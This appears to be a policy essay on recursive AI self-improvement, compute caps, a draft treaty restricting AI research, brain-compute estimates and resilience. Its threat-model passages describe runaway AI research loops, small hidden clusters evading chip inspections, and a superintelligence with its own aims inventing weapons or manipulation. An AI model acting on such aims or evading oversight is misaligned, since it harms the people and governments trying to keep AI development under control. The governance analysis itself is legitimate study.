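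The actual figure seems to be lower than 15 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that a newer Claude model had made them four times as productive. If that is right, research effort rose by about 9 per cent a point. A rise of 15 per cent a point would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Even the fourfold estimate is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed in early 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. A twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 per cent a point.

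The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as the Rosetta Stone paper estimates, and research inputs still grow threefold, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent, the same as the generous estimate of what AI contributes now. If efficiency grows tenfold, Anson Ho's estimate for pretraining and post-training together, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. But research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The loop has probably not become self-sustaining, but the data are too weak to rule it out, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

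They also show how a loop could accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's compute, and AI improves one until it needs almost no compute. Overall efficiency doubles, then stops improving until AI gets better at the other process. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with inventing new architectures. An AI system could likewise become very good at improving algorithms without getting much better at work that is harder to judge.

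Tadepalli, of the research centre GovAI, looks at whether the loop of AI speeding up AI research would become self-sustaining in the long run. In Tadepalli's model, this requires AI to improve in two ways at once. It must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will limit the pace of research. It must also need less compute to run, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips would provide the same amount of automated labour for more and more tasks.

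Tadepalli measures the first kind of improvement with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software. If long tasks are as common as Tadepalli assumes, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli then calculates the returns to research as 3.45, well above the required 1. But Tadepalli bases the assumption about long tasks on the 96 tasks in METR's test, and an AI company's research may involve a very different mix.

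The returns for the second kind, efficiency, are only just high enough. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, and the unrounded figures give returns of 1.07. The plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli points out that this is not the probability of a runaway loop, because it reflects the spread of published estimates and the model omits some important causes.

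If the compute needed for experiments counts for half of research input and has grown about threefold a year, the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to about 0.9. If σ is 1, the returns needed for runaway progress rise to 2. The model may also underestimate the chance of runaway progress, because it makes little allowance for AI systems that become better than the best people at choosing what to research.

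### What the companies report about themselves

Outsiders who want better evidence mostly have to rely on what AI companies say about themselves. Anthropic divided its AI research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. By this measure, Claude led, under human supervision, 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company published totals but not the list of tasks, so Tadepalli could not use the data.

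It's possible to work out roughly what such a share could mean. In Tadepalli's model, if AI did a share a of the tasks at no cost and people did the rest, research output could rise at most by a factor of:

1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

In this formula, σ measures how easily more work on one research task can make up for less work on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the maximum rise is 2.2-fold at a share of 26 per cent and about 370-fold at a share of 90 per cent. This is a simplification, since AI also helps people with tasks it cannot lead, and the work it does under supervision still needs human labour. But it shows how a modest speed-up today could be followed by a very large one as AI takes over the last tasks.

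Cunningham and colleagues report two other figures from Anthropic. The amount of code that each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Both figures are some evidence of a stronger feedback loop. But discoveries may not increase in proportion to code, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the models and chose the measures itself.

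Fist and colleagues point out that most of what they want companies to publish, such as how well AI does particular research tasks, is information companies have no legal duty to disclose.

### What chip limits could do to the loop

The same stock of chips runs both the automated researchers and their experiments. Once AI does nearly all the research, halving a company's chips halves both, so the production function gives half the output at any value of σ. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, runaway progress would then take 16 months instead of eight. With a tenth of the chips, it would take 80 months. The delay is shorter if λ is below 1, because a smaller workforce duplicates less of its own work.

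Reducing the number of chips therefore slows the loop whether or not experiments are the bottleneck. If they are, freezing the number of chips should be enough to prevent runaway progress, because experiments limit research output while ideas keep getting harder to find. If labour can replace experiments and r is above 1, a freeze doesn't prevent runaway progress, and even a deep cut only postpones it. But going from eight months to 80 would still give governments several years to respond.

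A cap on the size of training runs alone would do much less. A company with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could perform 10^24 FLOP, the most the MIRI draft would allow for a training run, in seven hours. It could therefore run more than 1,200 experiments of that size a year. If experiments have to be near the frontier to be useful, such a cap would even let companies run more useful experiments, because the frontier would stop moving. The MIRI draft's permission rule for smaller runs and its restrictions on research are meant to prevent this.

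Limiting chips would also weaken a separate feedback loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could make progress accelerate even if the software-only loop were too weak to do so alone. A firm limit on the number of chips would block the revenue loop regardless of how the dispute about experiments is resolved.

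Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research, rather than rely on experiments to slow the loop. They think such a system might lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Halting early is the safer choice if nobody can tell in advance whether σ is above or below 1. But it means imposing strict limits while the loop is still weak, when the evidence that it will become strong is as thin as the evidence that it won't.

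How soon governments would have to act is equally uncertain. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for automated AI research run from 2028 to 2033. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Forecasters METR surveyed in 2025 were more sceptical about a large acceleration. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. If the early dates are right, a treaty would have to start with inspections and chip shutdowns, because tamper-resistant meters are unlikely to be widespread before about 2032.

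A treaty that came too late would also have to deal with small hidden clusters. Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could do AI research, which no model of that size can do now. Sixteen H100s could run it at roughly 8,600 tokens a second, even at a tenth of the speed that the FLOP count implies. That would be enough for about 170 automated researchers writing 50 tokens a second each. But running them would take all sixteen chips, leaving none for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, a secret project with few chips would be held back the most.

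Eth and Davidson expect rapid software progress to quickly make rules based on computing power out of date for the leading developers. They want someone to monitor these companies' research progress and test the most powerful systems the companies use internally. Fist and colleagues describe two bills in the US Congress that would do part of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from companies' internal use of their models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover internal models that show, unprompted, that they can greatly speed up or automate AI research. The government could receive such a report before any customer had access to the model, but only after the company had built it, which Scher and colleagues think is too late to be safe.

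## Methods that would need few chips, and limits on research

Estimates of how long a compute cap could last mostly extrapolate from today's language models, so a very different training method could make the estimates irrelevant. If somebody learned to train human-level AI on a handful of chips, inspectors could account for every data centre and still miss the project. The best evidence that such a method could exist is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

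### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, tried to work out how much computing power would be enough to do any mental task that a brain can do. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He gave most weight to counting the signals between brain cells. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and he thinks each neuron fires about once every one to ten seconds. So between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross a synapse every second. He allows between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each one:

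(10^13 to 10^15 signals per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per signal) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

As a check, Carlsmith compared the brain's visual system with an image-recognition program that uses about 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten images a second. In his middle case, doing this as well as a person takes 100 times more computation, 10^12 FLOP/s, and uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's capacity. The whole brain would then need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls some of these inputs "very made-up". Estimates based on models of the retina go as high as 10^20. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is a less than 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21.

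At 10^15 FLOP/s, the rated speed of one H100, a person's first 30 years come to just under 10^24 FLOP, as in Eth and Davidson's estimate. That matches MIRI's proposed limit on training, but Carlsmith's range is too wide for the match to mean much:

| Assumed speed of the brain, in FLOP/s | H100s with the same rated speed | FLOP in 30 years | A training run of that size under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
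| 10^13 | 0.01 | About 10^22 | Just small enough to need no permission |
| 10^15 | 1 | About 10^24 | Just under the ban |
| 10^17 | 100 | About 10^26 | 100 times over the limit |
| 10^21 | 1 million | About 10^30 | A million times over the limit |

The comparison with an H100 also somewhat overstates what the chip can do. A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), an earlier essay by Steven Byrnes, objected that GPUs reach their rated speed only when multiplying large, dense tables of numbers. Brain activity is sparse, with most neurons silent at any moment, so a GPU imitating it might run far below that speed. On the other hand, the brain is only one example of an intelligent system. It had to fit inside a skull and run on the energy its owner could get from food, and a machine without those constraints might need less computing power.

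### Byrnes's case for a brain-like method

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and that a far better kind has yet to be discovered. He expects that no language model will ever found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He reasons that some algorithm can do this because people can.

Byrnes thinks the algorithm is fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random. The brain's design also didn't change much as humans evolved from the ancestors they share with chimpanzees, and humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which had little to do with life on the African savannah.

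The plan for the whole brain also has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or less than a gigabyte. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. So a newborn can't have inherited anything like a language model's store of knowledge, and adults must have learned most of what they know.

Byrnes thinks the scaling laws for language models are irrelevant to a new method, because different learning algorithms get different results from the same compute. He guesses that a new method could train a human-level AI on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. If Chinchilla is taken as the 2022 model, that is about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, a seventeenth of the amount that would require permission under the MIRI draft. A high-end gaming card rated at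 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s could do that much computation in under three months at full speed. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would take about a day.

Byrnes also expects very little warning. Language models gain human knowledge quickly by imitating human text, but in his view this naturally limits how capable they can become. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, much as the program AlphaZero learned board games from scratch. Reaching human level would then be the hard part, and going beyond it would take little more than extra training. He estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research, over at most two years. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it, so knowing where all the giant data centres are would help only marginally.

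Byrnes doesn't defend his prediction that language models will stall, and they have kept improving since he made it. Fist and colleagues describe AI in 2026 as regularly making breakthroughs in mathematics and as superhuman at many aspects of software development. That is still some way from running a company alone, so it doesn't refute him. Even if language models keep succeeding, a method that needs less compute could exist and threaten a compute cap, and good language models might help someone find it.

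### What thirty years of learning leaves out

The figure of 10^24 FLOP covers what one person learns, but not the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a brain able to learn so well. If researchers had to repeat much of that process on computers, the total computation could be vastly larger.

The genome's small size only partly resolves this worry. It limits how much information evolution could have encoded, but a short answer can still take a very long search to find. Byrnes himself notes that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a great deal of work to discover. Researchers do have advantages over evolution, because they can study brains directly and reason about why an idea failed. What is missing may therefore be human insight rather than computing power. A compute cap can do little to hold back insight, but nobody can say when it will come.

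The record so far gives reasons for doubt. After decades of work and billions of dollars, neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but according to Byrnes the theories disagree with one another and have produced only toy simulations. He takes this as a sign that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered, but it is equally a sign that they are hard to discover. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, but offers counterexamples including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, which people could have invented much earlier.

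Byrnes expects human-level AI in "probably 5–25 years" but adds that nobody really knows. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, a period that includes even the late end of that range.

Critics also doubt the sudden jump. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that even if intelligence has a simple core, the resulting algorithms could take a long time to develop. The first working version of a new method might also use far more compute than necessary. If it needed 1,000 times as much as Byrnes expects of the efficient version, it would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing. Byrnes replies that developers would make the method efficient while it still looked unimportant, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that a few months of work could shorten.

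His later essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers some support for this. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the correct settings for it, changes to the core learning algorithm improved training efficiency less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026. That suggests researchers get close to the limits of a new method fairly quickly. But he made the estimate quickly, outside his own field, and he doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence. Policymakers would probably do best to treat the brain argument as a serious possibility whose timing is unknown.

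### Why MIRI would restrict research

Scher and colleagues accept that a limit on training could not cope with a method like the one Byrnes describes. Their draft therefore restricts research as well, a step they call controversial and "normally a bad idea". They give three reasons:

- Steady gains in efficiency would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous. Governments might be unable to monitor those, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try.
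- Progress sometimes jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of average progress. Governments could see a steady trend coming and adjust, but a jump might give them little warning.
- Kinds of AI other than deep learning might succeed, and would probably need far less compute.

Forethought's finding that efficiency improves more slowly when compute is frozen weakens the first of these reasons but hardly affects the others. If Byrnes is right that researchers soon approach the limits of each method, the danger comes mainly from new methods, and the third reason matters most.

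The draft would restrict research that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute it needs. It would also restrict training spread across many small sites in ways that escape monitoring. Finally, it would restrict work on better ways to manufacture AI chips and on faster or more efficient chip designs, partly because a data centre with efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

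An international office would class each restricted topic as either "controlled" or "banned". Researchers could continue controlled work under supervision. Governments would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, teach or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal. The office could later extend the rules to brain-inspired AI and to mapping the brain's wiring if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

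*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. It would restrict any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable or more efficient, including when they are in use, and all research into AI other than machine learning. The office would have to consider even a small improvement that lets a chatbot answer with less computation. The MIRI team's version would restrict less ordinary work because it includes the words "significantly" and "dramatically", but officials would have to decide what those words mean.

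### Whom the rules would cover, and how anyone would check

The people who matter to frontier AI research may be few enough to track. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 credited contributors across six leading models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2. Allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The head of one Amazon laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a frontier model.

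About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main chip companies, and several million to tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues would concentrate on smaller groups than these, and would monitor chip manufacturers as companies rather than track every employee.

American and Chinese officials would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones, and the researcher's own government could supervise. Governments would also track where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and offers of asylum. Inspectors approving a training run would check it for unfamiliar methods, because a new algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

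Scher and colleagues would rely on incentives as well as penalties. They point to a centre that opened in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. Incentives for AI researchers might cost more, given what companies pay them, but the total would be tiny compared with the price of a large data centre.

These methods would work best on large companies, where many employees know what is going on. Scher and colleagues concede that a project on an alternative kind of AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware. Byrnes thinks the field is at this stage now, with people testing toy models and publishing the results online. He calls regulating that activity "a hell of an ask" and considers it too unlikely to be worth discussing. So the ban would be weakest against new kinds of AI, where it is most needed because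 chip limits don't restrict them.

A research ban might still delay a breakthrough. Scher and colleagues point out that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. If a breakthrough comes at random, at a rate proportional to the number of people looking for it, a ban that persuaded nine in ten to stop would make the average wait ten times longer, say 150 years instead of 15. The delay would be shorter if the people who carried on were unusually talented or had government support.

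Automated research could make a research ban harder to enforce, since nobody can monitor an AI system by checking where it is employed. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time did not obviously seem able to advance the field much by themselves. A year later, Anthropic's figures for its own research suggested that this was changing. If AI systems could do the research, a ban would again depend on chip monitoring to find the clusters running them.

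### Vague boundaries, free inquiry and secrecy

The exemption for applied research may be hard to apply. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it on translation between languages. An official reading a proposal for that work might well have classed it as a useful application and allowed it. A stricter official would have to block much harmless research, because a better training procedure for a network that reads medical scans may also train a better language model.

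Scher and colleagues propose a process rather than a precise boundary. The international office would answer researchers' questions and revise the categories as the science changed, while national agencies would keep in touch with people working near the boundary. The US National Nuclear Security Administration does something similar for nuclear secrets. But those secrets concern a fairly narrow set of materials and devices, while general methods for training neural networks are used very widely. Some researchers would probably avoid whole areas rather than wait for a ruling.

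Nuclear secrecy is also the main legal precedent for limiting what scientists may publish. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the American government went to court to block a planned article revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether this rule violates the constitutional right to free speech, and it is uncertain whether American courts would accept a similar rule for mathematics and software.

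Encryption is a less encouraging example for supporters. The United States used its arms-export rules to hold back private work on cryptography until 1996, but strong encryption is now standard in smartphones. In 1975, molecular biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous genetic experiments. AI researchers might accept similar guidelines if they shared MIRI's fears, but many don't.

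Fist and colleagues instead want AI companies to return to the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published detailed information about the design, data and training of GPT-3. They argue that the leading American and Chinese companies already know most of what such disclosures would contain, and that openness would help governments and outside scientists understand the risks. They make an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs.

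That exception would have to be large if a method needed only a few chips, since anyone who read the paper could use the method. Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown at that point would require one group to be well ahead and to keep its algorithms extremely secret. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a restriction was justified. A sensible compromise might be to publish what models can do and how dangerous they are, but not how to build them. This would satisfy neither side completely, because scientists often need the method to check the claim.

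### Power over researchers

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the agreement, and limits on research add to that risk. They say penalties for forbidden research may need to be severe, and in a footnote they suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The version of the agreement on the book's website also provides for monitoring researchers' "whereabouts", a word the MIRI team's draft leaves out.

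Their main reply is that a private race to superintelligence could leave a handful of people with unrivalled power, but this supports public control of AI companies at least as well as it supports a research ban. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear facilities. The new powers would therefore have precedents, but existing powers have also been open to abuse, so the precedents aren't much comfort.

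Scher and colleagues propose that several countries share control, that the law define each power narrowly, and that the system be as transparent as possible. These are good principles, but they conflict with other parts of the plan. Officials could change the definition of restricted research as the science advanced, so they would decide how narrow their power remained. Reports on researchers would be largely confidential, and Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing rules from intelligence agencies that can forbid sharing information even with oversight bodies. A government that adopted this part of the plan would need to give courts or legislators a firm right to see the files.

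### Resilience as an alternative

Some critics would rather prepare society to withstand dangerous AI than try to stop it from spreading. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour this approach in *AI as Normal Technology*. Fist and colleagues make resilience one of the seven areas of their plan. They want faster development of technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI, and they want governments to speed up the use of AI for defence.

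Resilience has an advantage if powerful AI needs few chips. Repairing software flaws or detecting a new disease early helps whether the attacker used a giant data centre or a gaming computer, and nobody has to find the computer first. The work is also useful if AI turns out to be less dangerous than MIRI fears, since ordinary criminals exploit software flaws and natural viruses cause epidemics. It also doesn't require anyone to decide which ideas are too dangerous to publish.

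Scher and colleagues call resilience a noble aim but think it would not be enough. Some attacks are much cheaper than the defence against them, and biological weapons may be an example. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, they may be too slow. AI might one day make all critical computer systems secure, but before then there would probably be a period when AI could attack those not yet secured. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapon or psychological manipulation that nobody has prepared for.

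The point about timing is persuasive, and it is also an argument for starting on defences early. The claim about unknown weapons is harder to assess. Scher and colleagues find it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology would be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against, but they don't explain how such weapons would work or estimate what a defence would cost. Their case would hold with less certainty, because even a modest chance of an unstoppable attack would be bad enough. The choice between resilience and prevention therefore depends on how powerful AI becomes. Resilience looks much more promising against people misusing AI as a tool than against a superintelligence with its own aims.

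Governments could do both, and use any time gained by restrictions to build defences. Byrnes doubts that either would work if a brain-like method goes from useless to superhuman in two years or less. The method would need too few chips for governments to restrain it, and society would have too little time to adapt. He puts more hope in working out how to align such a system before anyone knows how to build it, which researchers can begin now because they already have brains to study.
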